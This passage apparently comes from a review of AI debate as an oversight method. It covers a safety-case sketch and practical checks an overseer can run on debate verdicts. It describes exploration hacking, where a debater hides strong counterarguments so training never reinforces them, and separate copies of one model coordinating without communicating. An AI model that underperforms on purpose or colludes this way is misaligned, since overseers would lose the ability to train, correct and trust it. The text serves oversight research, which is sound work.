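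Diminishing returns from training can support the second part but not the third. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might hide a counterargument from people by never using it. Its performance would level off just as if it had run out of better arguments.

The safety case therefore needs what they call exploration guarantees, evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. They don't know how to obtain these, but suggest several approaches. In one, the trainer freezes the prover and continues training the estimator. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking.

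Other parts of the sketch also lack evidence. Buhl and colleagues leave the support for the stability assumption blank, and expect reliable human judgment to be among the hardest parts to secure. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones.

Shared blind spots affect the fourth claim. Before anyone uses a research paper by the agent, a version of the same model debates it several times, and the paper must pass every time. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of passing a false paper, one false paper in 100,000 passes five debates. If the debates all miss the same errors, one in ten passes. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system.

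They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the broader approach because alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use them to identify and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. By that standard, an overseer should decide before training begins what would count as a failure to converge.

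### Checks an overseer can run

Simultaneous debate can put two unrelated arguments side by side. The easiest way to avoid this is to have the copies alternate, or to give the judge each argument together with the reply it received. This concern rests on a mathematical argument, and none of the experiments described earlier compared verdicts on same-round and staggered pairs. An overseer who has kept transcripts of simultaneous debates could make that comparison without running new debates.

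The overseer can also run each debate twice, keeping the sides the same but changing who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey show that in feature debate, a large difference between the results is a warning sign. If optimal debaters leave the judge at 30% in one order and 70% in the other, they can defend any answer in between, and at least one of the two results is 20 points or more from the truth. A small difference is less informative, since the debate about twenty switches has the same wrong result in either order. Carro and colleagues partly tested this check and found that the second speaker usually had an advantage, but their design didn't keep the sides fixed.

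Restarting from different openings tests whether the later debate still depends on how it began. The overseer should choose openings that differ in substance and compare the verdicts as well as the arguments. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55% in the share of yes verdicts, at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer needs about 390 debates from each opening. None of the fixed-side experiments described earlier ran this check.

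Tracking the verdict by round shows whether the judge has stopped changing sides. The overseer should also record the judge's belief before the debate, and ask for a probability, since a yes-or-no verdict can hide a gradual change. In *Jagged Judges*, one round of pressure changed yes-or-no verdicts three to four times as often as ratings on a scale. After ten rounds, the verdicts had changed only 1.1 to 2.4 times as often, because the ratings had drifted. Using a fresh copy of the judge for each round, with the transcript up to that point, avoids pressure from repeated questioning. Chen and colleagues recorded probabilities by round, but their judge mostly decided in the final round, so a long period without change was not evidence that the verdict had settled.

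Finally, the overseer needs to know how much verdicts would change or agree without persuasion. For a fixed-side debate, this requires two baselines: the judge's answers when asked the question alone several times, and its verdicts when it reads the same transcript several times. Rennard and colleagues ran the first.

In consensus debate, Hao and colleagues and Shu both tested the effect of asking models to reconsider. Shu found that all seven models changed their verdicts at least as often after reading random verdicts with stock explanations as after reading real ones. In the real debates, 96.3% of changes were towards the majority verdict the model had seen. Counting changed verdicts would therefore have overstated how much the models learned from one another's reasoning.
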